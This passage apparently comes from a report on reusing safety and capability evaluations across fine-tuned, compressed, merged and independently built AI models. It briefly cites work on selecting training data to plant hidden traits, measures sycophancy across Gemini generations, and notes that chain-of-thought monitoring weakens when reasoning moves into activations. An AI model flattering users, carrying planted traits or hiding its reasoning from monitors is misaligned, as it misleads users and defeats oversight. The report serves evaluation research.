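If one variant of a model learns from another's output, the two can share a trait that is found in neither their common ancestor nor their visible training data. A developer who fine-tunes a model on text from another variant would have reason to repeat any behavioural test that variant failed. Separately built systems are less likely to acquire traits this way, but they may not be immune. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (2026) describes a way to pick examples from ordinary preference data so that models trained on them acquire a hidden trait, and the effect carried over to models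 with different architectures.

### Compression and merging

Compression rounds each weight to one of a limited number of values, without adding new data. Eight bits allow 256 values, four allow 16 and two allow only 4, so the errors grow quickly as the number of bits falls. Fraser and colleagues cite experiments by Kumar and colleagues (2024) that found more safety weaknesses at two bits than at four or eight.

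Plaut ran the model Qwen 3 32B on ToolEmu at both eight and four bits, and the scores barely moved.

| Qwen 3 32B | Safety, 8 bits | Safety, 4 bits | Helpfulness, 8 bits | Helpfulness, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before it acts | 1.69 | 1.73 | 2.76 | 2.81 |
| Without reasoning | 1.53 | 1.47 | 2.47 | 2.45 |

Turning off the model's reasoning lowered its safety score several times as much as halving the number of bits did. The scores are averages over 144 tasks, judged by another copy of Qwen 3 32B, so they can't show whether the two versions made mistakes on the same tasks. They also compare two compressed copies with each other, not with the original. Still, earlier results seem safest to reuse for copies compressed to four bits or more. A two-bit copy, such as the UkisAI model in LocalAI's gallery, needs its own safety test.

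The simplest merging method sets each weight of the new model to an average of the corresponding weights in its parents *A* and *B*, α*A* + (1 − α)*B*. The new model can inherit faults from both parents. *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* (Hammoud et al., 2024) found that popular merging methods transfer a parent's unsafe behaviour along with its expertise.

Han and Takahashi used the same kind of arithmetic to repair models and measured the effect. They subtracted the weights of a deliberately unsafe copy of Llama-3.2-1B from those of the official model, then added half the difference to each of their eight Llama models. Resistance to harmful requests rose by 5.9 points on average, while knowledge and reasoning fell by only 0.5. Subtracting the difference instead might well have the opposite effect, which a capability test would hardly detect. The evaluator of a merged model should therefore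 repeat the safety tests of both parents, including any that only one of them failed.

### Successive releases under one name

A new version of a product may be a fine-tuned copy of the old one or an entirely new model. In Keough's audit of Gemini models, which used 350 prompts and 8,830 responses, sycophancy rose between generations 2.0 and 2.5, then fell in generation 3.0. Without special instructions, the average score fell from 2.64 in generation 2.5 to 2.01 in generation 3.0, close to the generation 2.0 score.

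Sycophancy rose broadly, but the rise stood out on prompts where users demanded praise for their own brilliance. The 2.0 models declined or corrected these users in 72% of responses, the 2.5 models in 43% and the 3.0 models in 63%. On prompts that contained a false assumption, the rate stayed between 97% and 98% across all three generations, though this figure also includes responses given under extra instructions. An evaluator who repeated only the false-assumption prompts, and counted only whether the model corrected the user, would have missed the rise in sycophancy. The larger Pro model was more sycophantic than Flash in generation 2.5 but slightly less sycophantic in generation 3.0.

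Keough's scores are better for comparing generations than for judging any one of them. The main judge's scores correlated at only 0.23 with those of a small panel, mostly Keough and his relatives. But DeepSeek V3, a judge from a different developer, scored the same batch of responses and was about half a point more lenient on every generation, so the rise and fall in scores is unlikely to come from bias in the main judge towards one generation.

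The audit spans at least two lineages. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes the model as "not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model", so the improvement from 2.5 to 3.0 is a difference between two lineages that share a name. Neither the card nor Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) settles whether 2.0 and 2.5 share a pretraining run, so the decline between them could have happened within a single lineage. The summary states that later models in the Gemini 3 Pro family, including Gemini 3 Flash, are "based on" Gemini 3 Pro. That could mean shared weights or distillation into a smaller model. If Flash was distilled, it is a separately built system by the definition used here.

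Google's own tests also found mixed changes. According to the model card, Gemini 3 Pro broke content rules 10.4% less often than 2.5 Pro in text conversations, but 3.1% more often when the prompt included an image. Google reviewed the cases where the newer model did worse and judged them to be mostly false alarms or minor. The old version's results are mainly useful for deciding what to test again before adopting a new release.

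### What to repeat

A short test can catch a change of the size that Wang and colleagues typically found. With 440 requests, the difference between two models' rates of harmful answers has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so a rise from 32% to 40% is unlikely to be chance. With 100 requests, the standard error is nearly 7 points, and the same rise could easily be chance. Using the same requests for parent and variant makes the comparison more precise, because hard and easy requests then affect both scores alike. A few hundred short questions cost very little compared with a full agent evaluation, so it is reasonable to screen many variants this way and reserve the full evaluation for those that have changed.

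| Property | Does the parent's result usually hold? | Short repeat test |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge and broad capability | Roughly, after light changes. Scores can drop after heavy training on one task, sometimes because the form of the answers has changed. | A few hundred of the questions the parent answered, with unreadable answers counted separately from wrong ones |
| Refusal of harmful requests | Often not after fine-tuning or merging, even with harmless data. More often after compression to four bits or more. | The parent's harmful requests, with several answers to each |
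| Acceptance of harmless requests | Often not, and it can worsen while refusal of harmful requests improves | Innocent requests that sound dangerous, run alongside the harmful ones |
| Tone and flattery | Often not from one release to the next | Requests for praise and agreement, scored on a scale, with the instructions used in the product |
| Care in using tools | It lasted in Plaut's experiments, but good refusals in conversation do not predict it | A few dozen ordinary tasks with a missing detail or a hidden risk |
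| Trained-in habits and general attitudes | Often not if the new data is harmful or comes from a related model with the habit | Open questions far from the subject of the training data, some of them in its format. Hidden triggers can still escape. |

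## Errors shared by systems from different developers and architectures

Fine-tuned versions of a model often keep some of its faults, so an evaluator looking for new information has good reason to test another developer's model next. This helps only if separately built systems fail in different ways. Chang and colleagues' experiment gives limited evidence on that, because their models all had the same architecture and nearly all had the same post-training. Other researchers have compared answers from many developers' models, question by question.

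### Wrong answers on two leaderboards

Kim and colleagues used two public leaderboards, which publish each model's answer to every question, to measure how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. They then ran a regression to estimate how much each shared feature adds to this error agreement when the other features are held constant.

| | Hugging Face leaderboard | HELM leaderboard |
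|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Average error agreement | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Agreement by chance | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| Pairs of models above chance | 100% | 97.5% |
| Added by a shared developer | 0.066 | 0.022 |
| Added by a shared architecture | 0.076 | no data |
| Added if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 0.050 | 0.135 |

On the Hugging Face leaderboard, two models of average accuracy with different developers and architectures give the same wrong answer about 40% of the time when both are wrong, three times the chance level. Sharing both a developer and an architecture would raise this to about 54%. Switching to another developer therefore removes only a small part of the overlap. It removed almost none for the Google and Writer models on HELM, which gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong.

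The 0.076 figure for architecture probably reflects shared ancestry as well as shared design, because models with the same Hugging Face architecture label are often fine-tuned versions of one base model. It is also poor evidence about how transformers compare with other architectures, since the labels distinguish designs such as Llama's and Qwen's, which are both transformers.

Models' errors also overlap on tasks other than multiple-choice questions. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well job applicants' CVs matched 30 job descriptions, and compared the ratings with human ones. The errors of models from different companies correlated at about 0.65, and coming from the same company made no clear difference.

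### Better models make more similar mistakes

More accurate models share more of their errors, even when their developers and architectures differ. On HELM, raising both models' accuracy by one standard deviation adds six times as much error agreement as sharing a developer. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the effect starts smaller but grows as accuracy rises. When both models are two standard deviations above average in accuracy, it adds 0.146 to error agreement, about as much as sharing both a developer and an architecture.

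Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA, which corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Average similarity rose with accuracy on both question sets and in every subject of the larger one. The trend was steeper for instruction-tuned models than for base models, perhaps because developers use similar data for instruction tuning.

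Mistakes in the answer keys could produce a trend like this. If a key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer will appear to share an error. Better models make fewer real errors, so these false ones make up a larger share of their total. Wrong keys should be most common among the questions that most models are marked wrong on. Goel and colleagues found only slightly higher similarity on the hardest questions, so wrong keys are unlikely to explain the whole trend.

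Automated judges also share errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, a 2026 study of a panel of nine language models, found that all nine gave the wrong label to 51 of about 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The nine judges count as 2.2 independent judges under the formula for the effective number of systems, applied to errors on single items.

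*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compared AI models as judges that choose the better of two answers. Leading models from different providers had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. Six leading models were equivalent to only 1.9 independent judges, but adding five open models raised the number to 3.8. Mixing strong and weak models therefore added more variety than mixing providers. An evaluator looking for unknown failures might learn more from a weaker open model than from a seventh leading one, although some of the new failures will only reflect the weaker model's lack of ability.

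Shared errors also distort comparisons when a language model does the grading. A judge that makes the same error as the model it grades will mark the wrong answer correct. Goel and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B grade free-text answers without an answer key. It marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% and Llama 51%. Evaluators who compare lineages with a model judge should check its grades against human labels separately for each lineage.

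### Three forecasters with similar errors

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. A model's error on each question was the probability it gave for the event minus the known outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The three pairs of models had error correlations of 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, an average of 0.77. The average was 0.78 after Spiro removed questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training.

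With a correlation of 0.77, three forecasters are equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2, independent ones. Averaging the three models' forecasts would therefore be only slightly more accurate than using one. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, at which three people would be equivalent to 2.5 to 1.9 independent forecasters.

However, the outcomes themselves may cause much of the correlation. Every model's error subtracts the same outcome, so a surprising event pushes all the errors in the same direction. Suppose two forecasters pick their probabilities independently and at random from 0 to 1, and half the events happen. The outcomes have a variance of 1/4 and the random guesses a variance of 1/12. Since the outcomes are all that the two sets of errors have in common, their correlation is

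(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75

Two uninformed forecasters with nothing in common would therefore look almost as closely related as the three models. The 1.2 figure correctly describes how little averaging helps, but it is weak evidence that the models have the same flaws. The CV ratings have a similar problem, because each model's error is its own rating minus the same human rating.

All three models overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is a better sign of a common flaw. An evaluator still shouldn't use the 0.77 to plan a survey of general failure rates, because the budget formulas need the correlation between related systems' overall scores. That can be quite different from the correlation between their errors on single questions.

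### Frequent disagreement alongside shared errors

*Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It found that models with similar accuracy gave different answers to between 16% and 66% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. Among models with more than 60% accuracy, the range was 16% to 38%. Kim and colleagues' Hugging Face data come from the same 12,032 questions, so the contrast can't be explained by a different test.

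Yang and Wang counted every question on which two models' answers differed, including those one model got right, while Kim and colleagues looked only at questions both models got wrong. Both findings can hold for the same pair of models, as in this made-up example of two models that each answer 70% of 1,000 questions correctly.

| Result | Questions | Same answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 600 | Yes |
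| Only the first model right | 100 | No |
| Only the second model right | 100 | No |
| Both wrong, same option | 84 | Yes |
| Both wrong, different options | 116 | No |

These models disagree on 316 questions, or 32%, which is well within Yang and Wang's range. They also choose the same wrong option on 84 of their 200 joint errors, an error agreement of 0.42. Two independent models with the same accuracy would disagree on about half of all ten-option questions, so a rate of 32% is a sign that these models are alike.

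An evaluator looking for unknown failures should still find the second model worth testing, because it fails on 100 questions that the first gets right. If the models' errors were independent, that number would be 210. For a release decision about the second model, the first model's errors are a useful guide to where to look, but a third of the second model's failures are on other questions.

Models with equal accuracy may not be interchangeable. Yang and Wang had eight language models grade pupils' essays from a trial of a literacy programme. The programme's estimated effect was 0.44 with human graders and ranged from 0.19 to 0.35 across the eight models.

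### Transformers and state-space models

Most of the models in these comparisons are transformers. A transformer keeps a record of every token it has read and can look back at any of them through a mechanism called attention. A state-space model, such as Mamba, compresses everything it has read into a fixed-size memory and updates that memory with each new token. Processing long texts this way takes less computation but limits how much the model can copy exactly.

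A memory of *b* bits has 2ᵇ possible states, so it can distinguish at most 2ᵇ strings. There are *D*ⁿ possible strings of *n* characters from an alphabet of size *D*. If a model has to repeat a random string from memory, its chance of success is therefore at most 2ᵇ/*D*ⁿ. With 600 bits and a 64-character alphabet, it could store any string of 100 characters. At 101 characters, its chance of repeating the string exactly would be at most 1 in 64.

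Real state-space models have much larger memories, and ordinary text is easier to compress than random characters. A transformer avoids this limit because its memory grows with the text. The disadvantage also appears in practice. *From Architecture to Output* (Sadi, Tasin and Naeem, 2026) cites earlier work, including a 2024 study by Jelassi and colleagues, that found state-space models weaker at copying and at looking up associations in a text.

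Sadi and colleagues tested how architecture affects errors when the training data stay the same. They used five pairs of base models, each with a Pythia transformer and a Mamba model of similar size. Both families were trained on the same text, divided into tokens in the same way.

In the first test, each model in the largest pair answered only three of 200 difficult factual questions correctly, and both gave false answers to the same 182. This suggests that architecture makes little difference to missing knowledge, but the questions were too hard to reveal a small effect.

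The models differed much more when they answered from a text. The researchers placed a false statement, such as one naming Sydney as the capital of Australia, among unrelated true statements and then asked the models about it. The table shows how often each model repeated the falsehood when the text had 31 lines. It leaves out the smallest pair because those models often couldn't find the relevant line.

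| Size (Pythia / Mamba, in weights) | Pythia | Mamba |
|---|---|---|
| 410 million / 370 million | 94.6% | 50.8% |
| 1 billion / 790 million | 97.3% | 70.9% |
| 1.4 billion / 1.4 billion | 96.4% | 29.4% |
| 2.8 billion / 2.8 billion | 95.5% | 76.3% |

Four transformers from other developers repeated the falsehood at least 98.8% of the time. On this test, transformers with different training data behaved more alike than a transformer and a state-space model with the same data. The larger Mamba models could usually read the relevant line. The 2.8-billion-weight model gave the right answer in seven of eight cases when the text contained a true fact it had not learned in training. The gap also remained when the researchers counted only facts that both models in a pair had learned.

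Whether Mamba did better or worse depends on what the evaluator wants. The prompt included examples telling the model to answer only from the text, so a model that repeated the falsehood was following instructions. A company that wants its assistant to stick to supplied documents would prefer Pythia's behaviour, while one worried about false documents might prefer Mamba's. The size of the gap is also uncertain because each model comes from a single pretraining run, and the unusually low figure for the 1.4-billion-weight Mamba may be specific to its run.

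A second architecture can have a very different failure rate and still add few new failures. Across short and long texts, the largest Pythia and Mamba models both repeated the falsehood on 560 of the 666 items that contained one. Pythia alone repeated it on 90, and Mamba alone on 6. Testing Mamba after Pythia would therefore reveal almost no new failures, but testing Pythia after Mamba would reveal many.

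Goel and colleagues made a smaller comparison using models with 7 to 8 billion weights. They took a Mamba model and a transformer from the Falcon3 family and compared both with transformers of similar accuracy from Meta and Mistral.

| CAPA between | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon Mamba and Falcon transformer | 0.062 | 0.111 |
| Falcon transformer and Llama | 0.042 | 0.173 |
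| Falcon transformer and Mistral | 0.024 | 0.158 |
| Falcon Mamba and Llama | 0.017 | 0.067 |
| Falcon Mamba and Mistral | 0.011 | 0.058 |

Goel and colleagues concluded that a different architecture may not be enough to make models more diverse, but their figures are more favourable to architectural diversity than that conclusion suggests. Falcon Mamba, a state-space model, was less than half as similar to the Llama and Mistral models as the Falcon transformer was. However, a shared developer mattered more than a shared architecture among the base models, while a shared architecture mattered more among the instruction-tuned ones. Each group included only one state-space model, which is too few to establish which factor matters more.

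The models' internal representations also suggest that systems with different architectures are less alike but still similar. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (2026) compared Mamba with four transformers by checking whether two models placed the same texts closest together. On one set of texts, the average match at the final layer was 0.39 between transformers and 0.23 between Mamba and a transformer. On another set, the averages were 0.47 and 0.31. Even the weakest match was at least 35 times the chance level. Three-quarters of the way through the models, the gap almost disappeared.

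### Hybrid models, diffusion models and the limits of test methods

Similar average scores don't show whether models with different architectures make the same mistakes. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey of state-space models, reports the perplexity of three models, a measure of how badly each predicts text. A hybrid with 58 state-space layers and 6 attention layers scored 5.95, compared with 6.09 for a pure state-space model and 6.13 for a transformer.

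A diffusion language model starts with blanks or noise and fills in a whole passage over several rounds, whereas most language models write one token after another. Neither Goel and colleagues' architecture comparison nor Sadi and colleagues' experiment tested a hybrid or a diffusion model, so the studies described here include no item-level comparisons for either type. An evaluator therefore has no good basis for assuming that a transformer's results hold for them.

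Sometimes even the test method doesn't carry over from one architecture to another. In a second experiment, Sadi and colleagues corrected the first false statement in a model's answer and had the model continue from there. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. This method relies on the model writing from left to right. A diffusion model can work on the beginning and end of an answer at the same time, so there may be no single point from which to continue.

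Some evaluators read a model's written chain of thought for signs that it intends to deceive someone or knows it is being tested. This only works if the model reasons in text and the provider lets the evaluator see it. A model that did more of its reasoning in internal activations would leave less to read, so a transcript without those signs would be weaker evidence of safety. If an evaluator has to develop a new method for a new architecture, setting up evaluations for that lineage takes more work.

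### One model in two harnesses

The harness can change a result as much as the choice of model. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of simple games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores for GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses on the same day. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

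| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores in the two harnesses were 62.7% and 99.9%, but at different levels of reasoning effort. At the same level, scores in the two harnesses differed by 36 to 80 points. With no reasoning effort, Astra scored far higher in the Provider Adapter harness than at maximum effort in the Standard one.

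Comparing two models across different harnesses can therefore be badly misleading. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra's best was 62.7%. When both models use the same harness, the gap falls from 92 points to about 55.

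A harness can also make separately built systems fail together. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model got past the first level with the official harness. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's own harness, which let it keep its reasoning and condense the conversation. From the official results alone, an evaluator might have concluded that all the models shared a weakness, but the harness was the obstacle for at least one of them.

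ARC Prize now plans to report both results. The Standard harness is better for comparing models under equal conditions. An evaluator making a release decision needs the harness that customers will use. Running one model in a second harness may be more useful for finding unknown failures than testing another model in the first. Switching harnesses can also make an evaluation method unusable, because ARC Prize cannot see the reasoning that the Provider Adapter harness preserves.

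### Programs written independently

Engineers faced a similar question about ordinary software decades ago. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the programs vote on each answer. If the programs fail independently, two of them will rarely be wrong at once.

Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. They worked from the same specification without communicating, and the researchers ran each version on a million test cases. The programs were extremely reliable individually, but two or more failed on the same case substantially more often than independence would predict.

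To calculate the expected number, let *pᵢ* be the share of cases on which program *i* fails. If failures are independent, the probability that no program fails on a given case is

*P*₀ = Π(1 − *pᵢ*)

and the probability that exactly one fails is

*P*₁ = Σ *pᵢ* Π(1 − *pⱼ*), with *j* running over all the other programs.

The probability that two or more fail is then 1 − *P*₀ − *P*₁, which the researchers multiply by the number of cases.

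In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of people. They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, 48 of which passed an initial screening. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million test cases, compared with an expected 115.

Most of the faulty programs made the same geometry mistake. One condition depends on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. These programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. If the points lie almost in a line, the circle through them can be far larger than the smallest one that contains them.

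Using different agent systems reduced shared failures only a little. Among pairs of faulty programs, 65% of those from the same system failed on exactly the same cases, compared with 55% of those from different systems. But failures were not positively correlated in 32% of pairs from different systems, compared with 12% of pairs from the same system.

Programs can fail together without copying one another, simply because some cases are harder than others. Ron and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis by Eckhardt and Lee, whose main idea takes one line. Let θ be the probability that a newly written program fails on a particular case. Two independently written programs both fail on that case with probability θ². Averaged over all cases, this is

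E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

When some cases are harder than others for both programs, the programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Suppose each program fails 1% of the time on nine-tenths of cases and 41% of the time on the rest, and that failures are independent within each group. Each program's overall failure rate is 5%, so if failures were independent across all cases, both would fail on 0.25% of them. They actually both fail on 1.7%, almost seven times as many.

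If different cases are hard for two methods of building programs, the variance in the equation becomes a covariance, which can be small or even negative. In the example, if the second method's hard cases are a different tenth of the total, the two programs will fail together on only 0.09% of cases, less often than if their failures were independent. Separately built systems are therefore most useful when different cases are hard for each, which having different developers doesn't guarantee.

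Proponents of N-version programming objected to Knight and Leveson's work. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two researchers stressed that they had examined only one aspect of the method, whether versions fail independently. The method can still be useful if they do not. According to Ron and colleagues, Hatton later showed that several versions can be more reliable than one even when their failures are related.

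Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three from the 48 programs and had each group decide by majority vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. However, one very bad program accounts for more than half of the 387, and without it the average for a single program would be about 173. Voting eliminated the worst individual failures but couldn't correct the geometry mistake when two of the three programs shared it. The worst group still failed on 419 cases.

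A fault that many systems share is easier to find, because testing almost any of them may reveal it. An item that one system fails is a good early test for all the others, including those from different developers. Adding separately built systems helps most with finding rarer faults, provided the evaluator also tests the added systems on items that the first ones passed.

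## Predicting a system's results from tests of other systems

When systems share many of their errors, an evaluator can partly predict one system's results from another's. If the prediction is close enough, the evaluator can skip testing the second system and spend the money on something harder to predict.

### Filling in a table of scores

Matrix completion methods fill gaps in a table of numbers. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues, 2026) lists film recommendation as one use, where the gaps are ratings for films a viewer hasn't seen. In AI evaluation the rows are models and the columns are benchmarks, as in this made-up table.

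| | Science questions | Competition mathematics | Agent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 70% | 50% |
| Model B | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Model C | 70% | 50% | ? |

Model C is halfway between A and B on both known benchmarks, so the natural guess for its missing score is 30%. Each of these models can be described by one number, called a factor, which gives its position on the scale from B to A. But suppose a model D scores 70% in science, like C, and only 40% in mathematics. No single position fits both scores, so the method needs a second factor, such as the model's relative strength in some subjects.

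Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Only 2,604 of the 11,172 cells (23%) had a score. Their method, BenchPress, fills in the rest in four steps:

1. Convert each percentage *s* to log(*s*/(100 − *s*)), which stretches the scale near 0 and 100, where scores bunch together.
2. Rescale each benchmark so that its scores have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
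3. Predict each cell as *a* + *m* + *b* + *u*₁*v*₁ + *u*₂*v*₂. Here *a* is the overall average, *m* and *b* are the model's and the benchmark's distances from it, the two *u* values describe the model and the two *v* values the benchmark. The method picks the *u* and *v* values that best reproduce the known scores, with a penalty for large values.
4. Convert the prediction back to the original scale.

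The researchers hid known scores and predicted them using different numbers of factors, and two factors gave the smallest error. In parts of the table without gaps, two factors explained over 90% of the variance between models, though these parts were small (one had six models and 13 benchmarks). The first factor follows general capability. The second separates subjects, with coding and long texts towards one end and web search and competition mathematics towards the other.

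When the researchers hid half of each model's scores, BenchPress predicted the hidden scores with a median error of 4.6 points. They also looked for the five benchmarks that best predict the rest. Running GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1 lowered the median error to 3.93 points, and a cheaper set of five gave 4.55.

Both figures make the predictions look somewhat more accurate than they were. The researchers chose the five benchmarks using the same table they tested on, and they counted the five measured scores as predictions with no error. Models have 31 scores on average, so up to a sixth of the counted predictions were measurements.

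In a stricter test, BenchPress predicted the scores of each of 27 models using only models released earlier. The typical error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten. The last figure is hard to interpret because known scores again counted as perfect predictions, and ten known scores would be nearly half the total for a model with 21.

An evaluator comparing models mainly needs to get their order right. BenchPress correctly ordered 83.8% of all model pairs, and 92.1% of pairs whose scores on a benchmark were at least five points apart. Some mistakes are unavoidable because the public scores are inconsistent. A different harness can shift a score by more than five points, which is as large as the typical prediction error.

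### Which models are hard to predict

BenchPress's error varied about 40-fold from one model to another. To find out why, Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed parts of the table and repeated the predictions. The error rose when they removed every model whose scores had a correlation of at least 0.95 with those of the model being predicted. Removing all other models from the same provider had no clear effect, with p-values of 0.011 for percentage errors and 0.094 for errors in points, against a threshold of 0.01. A small effect is quite possible, since the first p-value only just missed a strict threshold.

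An evaluator deciding whether a test is safe to skip should therefore look for tested models with similar results, whoever made them. BenchPress can't reliably predict a model's results when there are no such models, so a full test is most informative in those cases. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also built a tool that estimates how reliable each prediction is, based on how much data supports it and how much different prediction methods disagree. The median error was only 1.83 points for the fifth of predictions the tool rated most reliable.

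For all of these results, the researchers kept only one setting of a model when the public record held several, such as different levels of reasoning effort, because otherwise "one variant could be read off almost directly from another". The 4.6-point error therefore applies to predictions from fairly distinct models, and an evaluator who has already tested a variant's close relatives should often predict its results more accurately. So a second full set of capability tests within a lineage seems to add too little information to justify the effort.

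However, the researchers assumed that near-duplicates are predictable but did not measure this. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show that the level of reasoning effort can greatly affect scores. The table also contains mostly capability scores, but fine-tuning often changes a model's refusals.

### Predicting a score from fifty questions

BenchPress can predict a model's score on a benchmark that nobody has run on it. An evaluator can also give the model a few of the benchmark's questions and estimate the full score from its answers. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 methods for doing this on 19 benchmarks, each with full results for at least 84 models. Each method could use a new model's answers to only 50 questions.

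The simplest method, plain sampling, tests a system on 50 random questions and takes the average. It missed the full score by 4.8 points on average, and BenchPress gets about as close without running any of the questions. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because the benchmarks differ and the figure for plain sampling is a mean while the one for BenchPress is a median. Still, BenchPress seems to save roughly the price of 50 questions on a cheap question-and-answer benchmark. It could save far more on agent benchmarks, where 50 tasks may be the whole test and cost over a thousand dollars.

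The other methods also use the results of models already tested in full. One takes the same kind of random sample and uses regression to predict the full score from the answers to those 50 questions. When the researchers drew the new models at random from the same pool as the tested ones, its error was on average 37% smaller than that of plain sampling. Choosing the questions more carefully, by picking the most promising of 10,000 random sets, increased this reduction only to 42%.

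Zhang and colleagues then used the weaker half of the models to predict the top 30%. The table gives each method's average error in points for both situations, including that of a corrected method explained below.

| Method | Similar models, 50 questions | Similar models, 100 questions | Stronger models, 50 questions | Stronger models, 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 4.8 | 3.3 | 4.6 | 3.1 |
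| Regression | 2.9 | 2.1 | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Corrected prediction | 3.3 | 2.3 | 4.0 | 2.8 |

Regression had about three times the error of plain sampling on the stronger models, probably because it was fitted only to weak models and pulled its estimates towards their scores. More questions barely helped regression, which still missed by 11.1 points with 200 questions, compared with 2.0 for plain sampling.

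Zhang and colleagues' averages don't support their further claim that plain sampling with twice as many questions beats every other method, even for similar models. On average, regression with 50 questions missed by 2.9 points, while plain sampling with 100 missed by 3.3. The claim does hold for stronger models, where plain sampling with 100 questions had a smaller error than any other method with 50.

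The failure on stronger models seems to conflict with BenchPress, which predicted results more accurately for high-scoring models than for low-scoring ones. But when BenchPress predicted a strong model's results, the table usually still included other strong models for comparison, whereas Zhang and colleagues removed them all. Results are therefore hard to predict when a model is stronger than every reference model, not simply when it scores high.

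This explanation also fits another of Zeng and Papailiopoulos's tests, in which BenchPress predicted results for the newest third of models less accurately from the oldest third than from the middle third. Their test on 27 new models was less demanding than Zhang and colleagues' test because a model released earlier isn't necessarily weaker. An evaluator who expects a new model to outperform every model tested so far should rely on the new model's own answers.

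### Correcting a prediction with real answers

The corrected method uses other models' results without letting a bad prediction bias the estimate:

estimate = *y*asked + (*p*all − *p*asked)

Here *y*asked is the new model's real average on a random sample of questions. The other two terms are averages of predictions made from other models' results, *p*all for the whole benchmark and *p*asked for the sampled questions.

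Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and the new model answers 62% of a random 100 correctly. Predictions based on other systems' results average 70% for those 100 questions and 64% for all 1,000. The sample was therefore probably easier than the full benchmark, and the estimate is 62 + (64 − 70), or 56%. The predictions were 8 points too high on the sample, but subtracting one average prediction from the other cancels any error that is the same for every question. Filling in the 900 missing answers with predictions would have given 63%.

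Zhang and colleagues adapted this estimator from other areas of statistics, where it is called augmented inverse propensity weighting. It beat plain sampling on 18 of 19 benchmarks even when the new models were stronger. The gain was small, though, at 12.6% with 50 questions and 2.3% with 200.

Fisch, Deutsch and colleagues (2026), in *CollabEval*, combine the same correction with matrix completion. The columns of their table are single questions, and the procedure is as follows:

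1. Put a random selection of questions to the new model and divide them into groups.
2. Hide the answers in one group. Predict them from the remaining answers and the older models' results.
3. Repeat this for every group, so that each real answer has a prediction made without it.
4. Average the predictions for the questions nobody asked, and apply the correction.
5. Calculate a confidence interval from how the real scores and the predictions vary together.

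Hiding the answers matters because a method that has seen them would seem more accurate than it is on new questions. If the evaluator chooses the questions at random, the intervals are valid for large samples even when the predictions are poor. In tests on five benchmarks, intervals designed to contain the true score 90% of the time did so about that often.

The gain depends on ρ, the correlation between predictions and real scores. If the benchmark is much longer than the sample and the correction is optimally weighted, the variance of the estimate falls to 1 − ρ² times its original value. A correlation of 0.6 makes the interval 20% narrower, and a correlation of 0 leaves it unchanged.

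CollabEval narrowed the intervals for single models by over 20% on average when the sample was a small part of the benchmark. With about 45% of the questions, it was as precise as plain sampling with 60%. It narrowed the intervals for differences between two new models by more than 30%, and asking both models the same questions helped.

These gains are larger than those Zhang and colleagues found for stronger models. On three of the five benchmarks, Fisch and colleagues left out one or two systems at a time, so systems similar to the omitted ones probably remained in the table.

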